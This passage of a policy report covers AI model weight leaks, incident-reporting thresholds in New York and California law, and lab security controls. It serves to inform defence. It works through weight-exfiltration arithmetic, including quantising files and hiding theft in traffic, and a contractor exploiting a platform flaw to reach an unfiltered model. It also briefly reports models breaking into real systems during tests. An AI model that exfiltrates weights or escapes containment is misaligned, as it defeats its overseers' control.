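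LLaMA's weights left Meta's control without permission, which would have satisfied the first half of New York's original definition. The second half would have been harder to meet, because it required demonstrable evidence that the leak made mass casualties or $1 billion in damage more likely. Meta had published little to suggest it had looked for any. A developer that never tests a model for dangerous abilities has no such evidence, so it has less to report than one that does. The amendment did not fix this flaw in the original wording.

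Whether Microsoft would have had to report the WizardLM-2 release depends on which risk the bill covered. The release was deliberate, so it was only loosely an "inadvertent release", but skipping a required approval is easy to describe as the failure of an administrative control. The model was nearly harmless, so Microsoft would have had nothing to report if only the danger from the released model counted. But the skipped approval was also a safeguard for other Microsoft models, and a regulator interested in the developer's safeguards would want to hear about such a near miss. The bill's wording, which referred to incidents "affecting the frontier model", favors the narrower reading, under which only the released model's danger counts.

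A regulator could read the phrase about failed controls broadly enough to cover the release of Claude Code's source code, but could hardly show that releasing code without model weights increased the risk of mass casualties.

Mythos Preview is the strongest case under the bill's original text. Contractors used a frontier model without permission while its filters against help with biological weapons were off. Critical harm required the model to act without meaningful human intervention, so a human hacker using it to break into a bank would not have counted. But the model could find and exploit flaws without supervision, and the missing filters concerned a kind of weapon the bill named. Anthropic would have had to inform New York within 72 hours of learning about the incident in April, while the public did not get the same facts until August. Under the EU code, it is unclear whether exploiting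 a flaw to get an API key is a serious breach if nobody took the weights.

A developer can also violate the amended New York law without having to report the violation. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. If a developer's framework promised a test before every release and the developer forgot to run one, it might be liable for a penalty but have no duty to report the omission.

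### Arguments for a low threshold

The best reason to collect reports of near misses is that there are many more of them than of accidents. Ten developers like the invented one used earlier to estimate the danger of harmless leaks would together have 50 slips a year, and on average one of those would involve dangerous material. If one dangerous slip in five ends in an injury, a regulator that collected reports of every slip would receive 50 a year, while one that collected only reports of injuries would receive one every five years.

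If all ten developers adopted a new safeguard that halved their slips, the first regulator would see its reports fall from about 50 to about 25, and could be fairly sure within a year that something had improved. The second would expect one injury per decade instead of two. The chance of a decade with at most one injury would be 74% with the safeguard and 41% without it, so the second regulator could still be unsure after a generation whether the safeguard worked.

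Early reports also allow someone to act before harm occurs. If the developer of a model like Mythos Preview promptly reported a leak, the authorities could warn hospitals and power companies to install updates faster. New York's lawmakers gave a similar reason in their findings in S. 8828, where they called timely reporting essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which would include risks that have not yet injured anyone.

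In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California will have to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. A threshold that excluded all the leaks in the table and the break-in at Hugging Face is too high by that standard.

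### Arguments for a high threshold

A low reporting threshold can produce more reports than anybody can read. Fifty a year would be manageable, but that figure depends on a narrow definition of what must be reported. If developers had to report every time an agent did something unrequested, they could send thousands of trivial reports, partly to avoid being accused of hiding something. A small state office might then miss the important ones.

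Companies also worry about liability, and this is probably the strongest objection. A report is a written admission that something went wrong. New York exempts reports from its public records law, but its office must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in itself, and the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed the company within weeks, according to Axios. Investigating a serious break-in is reasonable, but other companies may conclude that they are better off not disclosing a harmless near miss.

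Reports could also reveal weaknesses to attackers or expose trade secrets. These problems are easier to solve, because reports can stay confidential, with details published only after the weakness is fixed. New York's law already restricts which staff may see reports about internal use, and bars the office from revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses in its annual summaries. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal.

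The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and California caps its fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. With the smaller fines, New York could have kept more of the lower threshold, but it cut back both.

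### Confidential reporting in aviation and AI

US aviation combines a high threshold for mandatory reports with a low one for voluntary reports. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. Nearly everything else can go to the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which runs the system, removes names from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The system receives on the order of 100,000 reports a year, so a low threshold can be workable even when it brings in many reports.

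The arrangement addresses the liability objection by separating the people who learn from reports from those who enforce the rules. New York and California separate these roles less and have set up only mandatory reporting. A developer could try to submit a near miss to New York voluntarily, but the form requires an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a near miss doesn't qualify. The law also offers no protection in return for submitting one.

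Copying the aviation system would not be simple. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, direct or repair aircraft in the United States, so a report without a name is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies develop leading AI models. In April 2026, readers of an anonymous report about a source map in a popular coding assistant would have known which company it described. Combining several years of reports would help hide their sources but make them less timely. New York's first annual summary of anonymized incidents is due in 2028, and the reporting threshold is so high that there may be too few incidents to combine.

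Individual engineers could also report incidents, as pilots do, but they would have more to fear from their employer than from the government. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 protects employees who blow the whistle, while the RAISE Act does not.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could be useful after an episode like the Mythos leak, because data-labeling vendors often work for several developers, and a flaw in one vendor's platform may expose them all. Members can be more candid with the Forum because it cannot fine them. But it doesn't publish what they share, so outsiders can't tell whether members shared information about any of these leaks. The Forum would not have warned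 the public or developers outside it, such as Mistral.

A mandatory rule could be narrower than New York's original text and still catch the leaks that matter most. For example, developers might have 72 hours to report any unauthorized access to a model they had restricted because of dangerous abilities, and any release of its weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Like the 500-foot rule for aircraft, this would depend on a fact that people can check. It would have covered Mythos Preview and none of the other leaks. However, a company that neither tested its models nor restricted the dangerous ones would have nothing to report. Developers could report source maps, forgotten tests and blog drafts to a confidential scheme without penalties, since many small reports might reveal more than a single large one.

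## Security and release controls after the leaks

A change counts as a corrective action only if it would have prevented the event and the company made it because of the event. Leading AI developers have tightened their security considerably since 2023, mostly to prevent theft of their model weights. Few of those measures would have prevented the leaks, and companies seem to have adopted most of them for other reasons.

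### What each control blocks

| Control | What it blocks | Leaks it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with copies of the weights | A recipient or employee passing on a copy | LLaMA, Miqu |
| Hosting the model instead of sending out the weights | A recipient passing on a copy | LLaMA, Miqu |
| Approval by a second person | One person, or a thief with one person's credentials, acting alone | WizardLM-2, if the rule also covered publishing |
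| A limit on outbound data | An intruder copying weights over the network | None |
| Automatic checks before publication | Stray or unapproved files going out | WizardLM-2, both leaks of Claude Code |
| Private-by-default storage | A forgotten setting making files public | Anthropic's draft files |
| Review of vendors | Contractors misusing their access, or flaws in a supplier's systems | Claude Mythos Preview |

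Sora is missing from the table because a daily limit on each tester's requests would have helped more than any of these controls.

Reducing the number of people who hold the weights makes a leak less likely. In the earlier illustration, going from 1,000 people to ten cut the chance of at least one leak from 63% to 1%. Hosting the model reduces the risk further, since users never get a copy to pass on.

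Two-person approval means that an employee who needs the weights must get a colleague's approval. In an October 2024 plan that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also proposed requiring employees to give a reason and granting them only temporary access. The benefit depends on how carefully the colleague checks the request. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would try to take the weights. If colleagues refuse nine in ten improper requests, one employee in 10,000 would succeed. If they refuse only one in 20, about one in 1,050 would. Even a careful colleague will approve somebody who has a good reason for access and leaks the files later.

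Private-by-default storage protects people who forget a setting, but a company can also block unsafe storage altogether. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists technical controls that prevent anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Anthropic evidently knew how to enforce a storage rule a month before its blog drafts leaked, but it had done so only for its most valuable files.

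Reviewing a vendor can mean checking whom it hires, testing its platform for flaws, and limiting its workers to the models they need. For Mythos Preview, background checks might not have been enough, because the contractors got their API key through a flaw in the platform. Anthropic's February list includes a rule that could have helped. It rejects even valid credentials if the request comes from an unapproved network location. Anthropic described the rule as protecting privileged resources, and the rule apparently did not stop the contractors from using their key.

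### Limits on outbound data

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. Because weights are far larger than most data that leaves a company's network, an intruder has to copy them slowly or cause a surge in traffic that the company can detect and block.

The largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes, or 1,040,000 megabits. Copying it takes

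1,040,000 ÷ 100 = 10,400 seconds, or about 3 hours, at 100 megabits per second, and

1,040,000 ÷ 1 = 1,040,000 seconds, or about 12 days, at 1 megabit per second.

A thief could finish the faster copy overnight, before security staff arrived in the morning. The slower copy would give staff 12 days to notice. Newer models are harder to steal this way because they are bigger. Anthropic has described its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the table includes a hypothetical model of two terabytes. It also includes quantised copies, since a thief with enough access could shrink the files first.

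| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA, 130 gigabytes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| The same model at four bits per parameter, 33 gigabytes | 44 minutes | 3 days |
| Hypothetical newer model, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 6 months |
| The same model at a quarter of the size, 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |

The limit has to apply to the total traffic. If it applied to each machine separately, a thief who controlled ten machines could finish in a tenth of the time. It also has to leave room for customers. Suppose 100,000 people are using a hosted model at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Their answers alone come to 160 megabits per second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that traffic would need about 116 days to take two terabytes. That would give the developer a good chance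 of catching the theft, but only if somebody was checking what the traffic contained.

None of this would have stopped the LLaMA leak. Meta had built its download servers to send out weights, and they sent Presser the files at 220 megabytes per second, 1,760 times the speed a limit of one megabit per second would allow. The original leaker had also received the files legitimately, and shared them from a computer that Meta did not control. Limits on Mistral's network would not have stopped the Miqu leak either, because Mistral had given the older model to a customer, whose employee leaked it. An insider can also bypass the network by carrying out weights on a drive, unless the company prevents people from copying them onto one.

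### RAND's five security levels

Several developers now describe their security on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote in 2024 for RAND, a US research institute. They identified 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The levels correspond to the strongest attacker that a system can probably resist:

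1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy targets.
3. Organized cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies.
5. The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them.

Insiders therefore first appear on the scale at level three. RAND's nine categories of attack, listed in Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain*, also include recruiting or pressuring people with access. The leakers of LLaMA and Miqu worked outside the companies whose models they leaked and did not have to get past any security to obtain a copy, so they do not belong in this group.

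Unintended release fits the scale even less well, because the levels measure resistance to people trying to take the weights. A developer could reach level four and still have a researcher publish a model before a required test. RAND's advice to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access would still help, because fewer people could then publish a model by mistake.

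Developers seldom reveal which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing level two and moving into level three, and that some might have started on level four. If that is right, a determined state could probably steal most labs' weights.

### What Anthropic promises

In the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's own AI safety levels and is different from RAND's level three. The protections for model weights are meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing them, and include more than 100 controls. Besides two-person approval and outbound limits, Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices and makes privileged users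 log in again every hour.

Anthropic excludes three groups from this aim: states that specifically target it, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because the February report defined it by access, not skill. It covers insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Until May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion that month, when it also put the ASL-3 standard into effect.

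Anthropic is therefore least confident of stopping the people in the best position to leak the weights. Two-person approval and monitoring still apply to them, but Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against them. In February it said that such protection would require more investment than it had yet made.

As of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by staff and models. By July 2027, it wanted to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements that it has not published in full. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, but it reports on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met a different goal, on finding ways around its own filters, nearly three months early.

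For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's level four. For models that can automate AI research, it also recommends controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. It says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

About once a year, an outside firm will review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so the firm could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report but would not have to test whether anyone could steal the weights. Outside experts must review a risk report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review, but had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

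Some outside review has happened without such a request. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) commented on the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced greater access for outside evaluators. Their review is useful for judging Anthropic's arguments about misbehaving models, but they did not inspect the company's security controls.

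### What Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's scale more directly. The April version sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for models that people could badly misuse. According to a Substack analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this standard is RAND's level two plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google thus includes insiders in a standard comparable to one where Anthropic excludes those with the most access, though Google's promise to take measures against insiders is weaker than a promise to stop them. Under the framework's previous version, a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers would require level four, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The Substack analysis criticizes the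 new version for relying on Google's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI and Meta. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability. The controls it describes include giving each person only the access their work requires, and regular audits by outside security firms. An outside audit would be a better check on the security of model weights than Anthropic's procedural review if the auditor tests the controls and the public learns something about the results.

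Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical-risk models. For critical-risk models, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which makes it hard to say what would violate the promise. Meta shared LLaMA much more widely than the framework allows for high-risk models. Applying the access limits to LLaMA would have made its leak much less likely, but the model would almost certainly have fallen below the high-risk threshold.

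### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a further set of promises in the Accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3 the White House announced dates for carrying it out, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

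| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls into effect |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 (a target) | Have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only this would examine whether a model could break out of a test, and could ignore who holds the weights or what staff upload. The companies could give their auditors a broader task, but the announcement contains no such request. Microsoft and Mistral did not sign the Accord, so it would not have covered WizardLM-2 or Miqu even with broader audits.

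Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules. Each developer will hire its own auditor, and an auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

### Did the leaks cause the changes?

Anthropic's plan for two-person approval dates from October 2024, four months before Claude Code's source first leaked, so none of the Anthropic leaks in this report can have prompted it. LLaMA and Miqu had leaked by then, and people at Anthropic had noticed LLaMA's leak, since Clark wrote about it. But the company gave a different reason for putting its ASL-3 controls into effect in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons well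 enough to require those controls.

The growing capability of models is also the best explanation for Google DeepMind's security standards. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a level of security for each level of dangerous capability and noted that people who obtain a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. LLaMA would have been a good example of a model beyond its developer's control, but Google had enough reason to worry about its own models without that example.

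RAND's scale is mainly about theft. RAND said it did the work because weights are valuable to attackers and because public and political interest in preventing misuse and theft was growing. The LLaMA leak may have contributed to that interest, since RAND published an interim version of the report later the same year. This is the most plausible way the leak could have influenced weight security, but it is indirect and hard to prove.

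Concern about copying by competitors seems to have influenced security at OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had sped up efforts to tighten its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The new measures reportedly included restricting which projects staff could see and blocking unapproved internet connections. The Sora protest took place only two months before DeepSeek's release, but these measures would not have stopped artists from sharing a credential.

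Leaks have a stronger claim to have caused some smaller changes:

| Change | Did a leak prompt it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More automation in Claude Code's release process | Yes | Cherny announced it as a response to the leak |
| Closing the route that contractors used to reach Mythos Preview | Yes | Anthropic closed it on the day it learned of the access |
| Better screening at Anthropic's vendors | Probably | Anthropic dated the weakness to before April 2026, the month of the tip |
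| Microsoft's central release process | Possibly | It came after WizardLM-2, but Microsoft also cited EU law |
| Faster work on Anthropic's list of security improvements | Possibly | The timing fits, but Anthropic gave no such reason |
| Anthropic's project to keep more data | Probably not at first | Anthropic finished the underlying study before the Mythos leak |

The last two changes come from Anthropic's record of its own goals. On May 5, 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the access to Mythos Preview, the company postponed some experimental security research to speed up its list of ordinary improvements, which it said would do more for safety. Three embarrassing exposures in six weeks might well have persuaded managers of that, but so might the arrival of a model that finds thousands of software flaws. Anthropic's study of how longer data retention could improve its safeguards went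 to the company's leaders on March 29, nine days before it announced Mythos Preview. The leak can't have prompted the study, though it may have made the case for keeping data more urgent.

Admitting that a leak forced a change could embarrass a company or help someone suing it, so a company's silence is weak evidence that the leak changed nothing. But Anthropic has been willing to name other incidents. Its August 2026 post about improving its security opens with incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The company has published nothing similar about the draft files.

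The motive for the new controls matters because it affects what they cover. Controls adopted because of dangerous capabilities usually apply only to models that have those capabilities. For example, Anthropic did not require ASL-3 protections for its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a sensible way to spend a security budget, but it leaves blog drafts, software packages and minor research models outside the strictest rules, and several of the leaks began with such material.

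### What tighter control costs

Outside researchers lose the most when developers stop sharing weights. Many of them study the numbers inside a model as it processes a text, which an ordinary hosted service does not provide. A developer could send these numbers on request, but the files are enormous. The largest LLaMA has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token. Recording them all for a text of 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, takes

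1,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 gigabytes.

Sending this at 1 megabit per second would take about three hours, and the data for a hundred such texts would be as large as the model. A limit strict enough to protect the weights would therefore block much legitimate research. Researchers could instead send their analysis program to the developer, which would run it beside the weights and return only the results. The developer would then have to check every program for attempts to smuggle weights out, and it could refuse studies that might embarrass it.

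Defenders of tight control can reply that researchers have plenty of open models to study. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders have open weights. These are good enough for much of the research that Meta wanted to support in 2023, but they can't fully replace access to the strongest closed models, which may have dangerous abilities that weaker models lack. It seems reasonable to let a few outside researchers study those closed models inside the developer's own systems, under the same rules as staff.

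Inside a company, the main drawback of access controls is the time they take. Suppose that 400 researchers each ask for access to weights three times a day, and that a colleague spends five minutes on each request. That takes 100 hours a day, the work of more than 12 full-time employees, and people with that many requests to review will soon approve them without reading them. Anthropic's 2024 plan has a good solution, which is to give researchers tools that run experiments without giving them access to the weights. If these tools eliminated nine in ten requests, colleagues would have time to read the rest.

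Anthropic has considered doing its work on isolated networks, which would make stealing weights over the internet much harder, but by May 2026 it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. Closer monitoring of staff could discourage reporting, since engineers who know that an AI reads everything they do may be slower to admit an honest mistake or to tell a regulator about a dangerous one. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but staff could find it harder to trust that anonymity if there are complete records of their work.

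Anthropic also argues that some precautions, including RAND's level four, make sense only if competitors take them too, because a careful company might otherwise fall behind (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). This argument is weaker for weight security than for most precautions, since a company's weights are its most valuable property. It is stronger for full protection against the most capable states, which might cost a company more than a theft would, even if the public would lose far more. Despite competition, in November 2026 Anthropic held back its next model for at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the release was delayed, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that training was.

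These drawbacks do not justify leaving out the controls that would have prevented the accidental releases. Automatic checks before publication add little delay, and private-by-default storage requires one extra click to publish a file.
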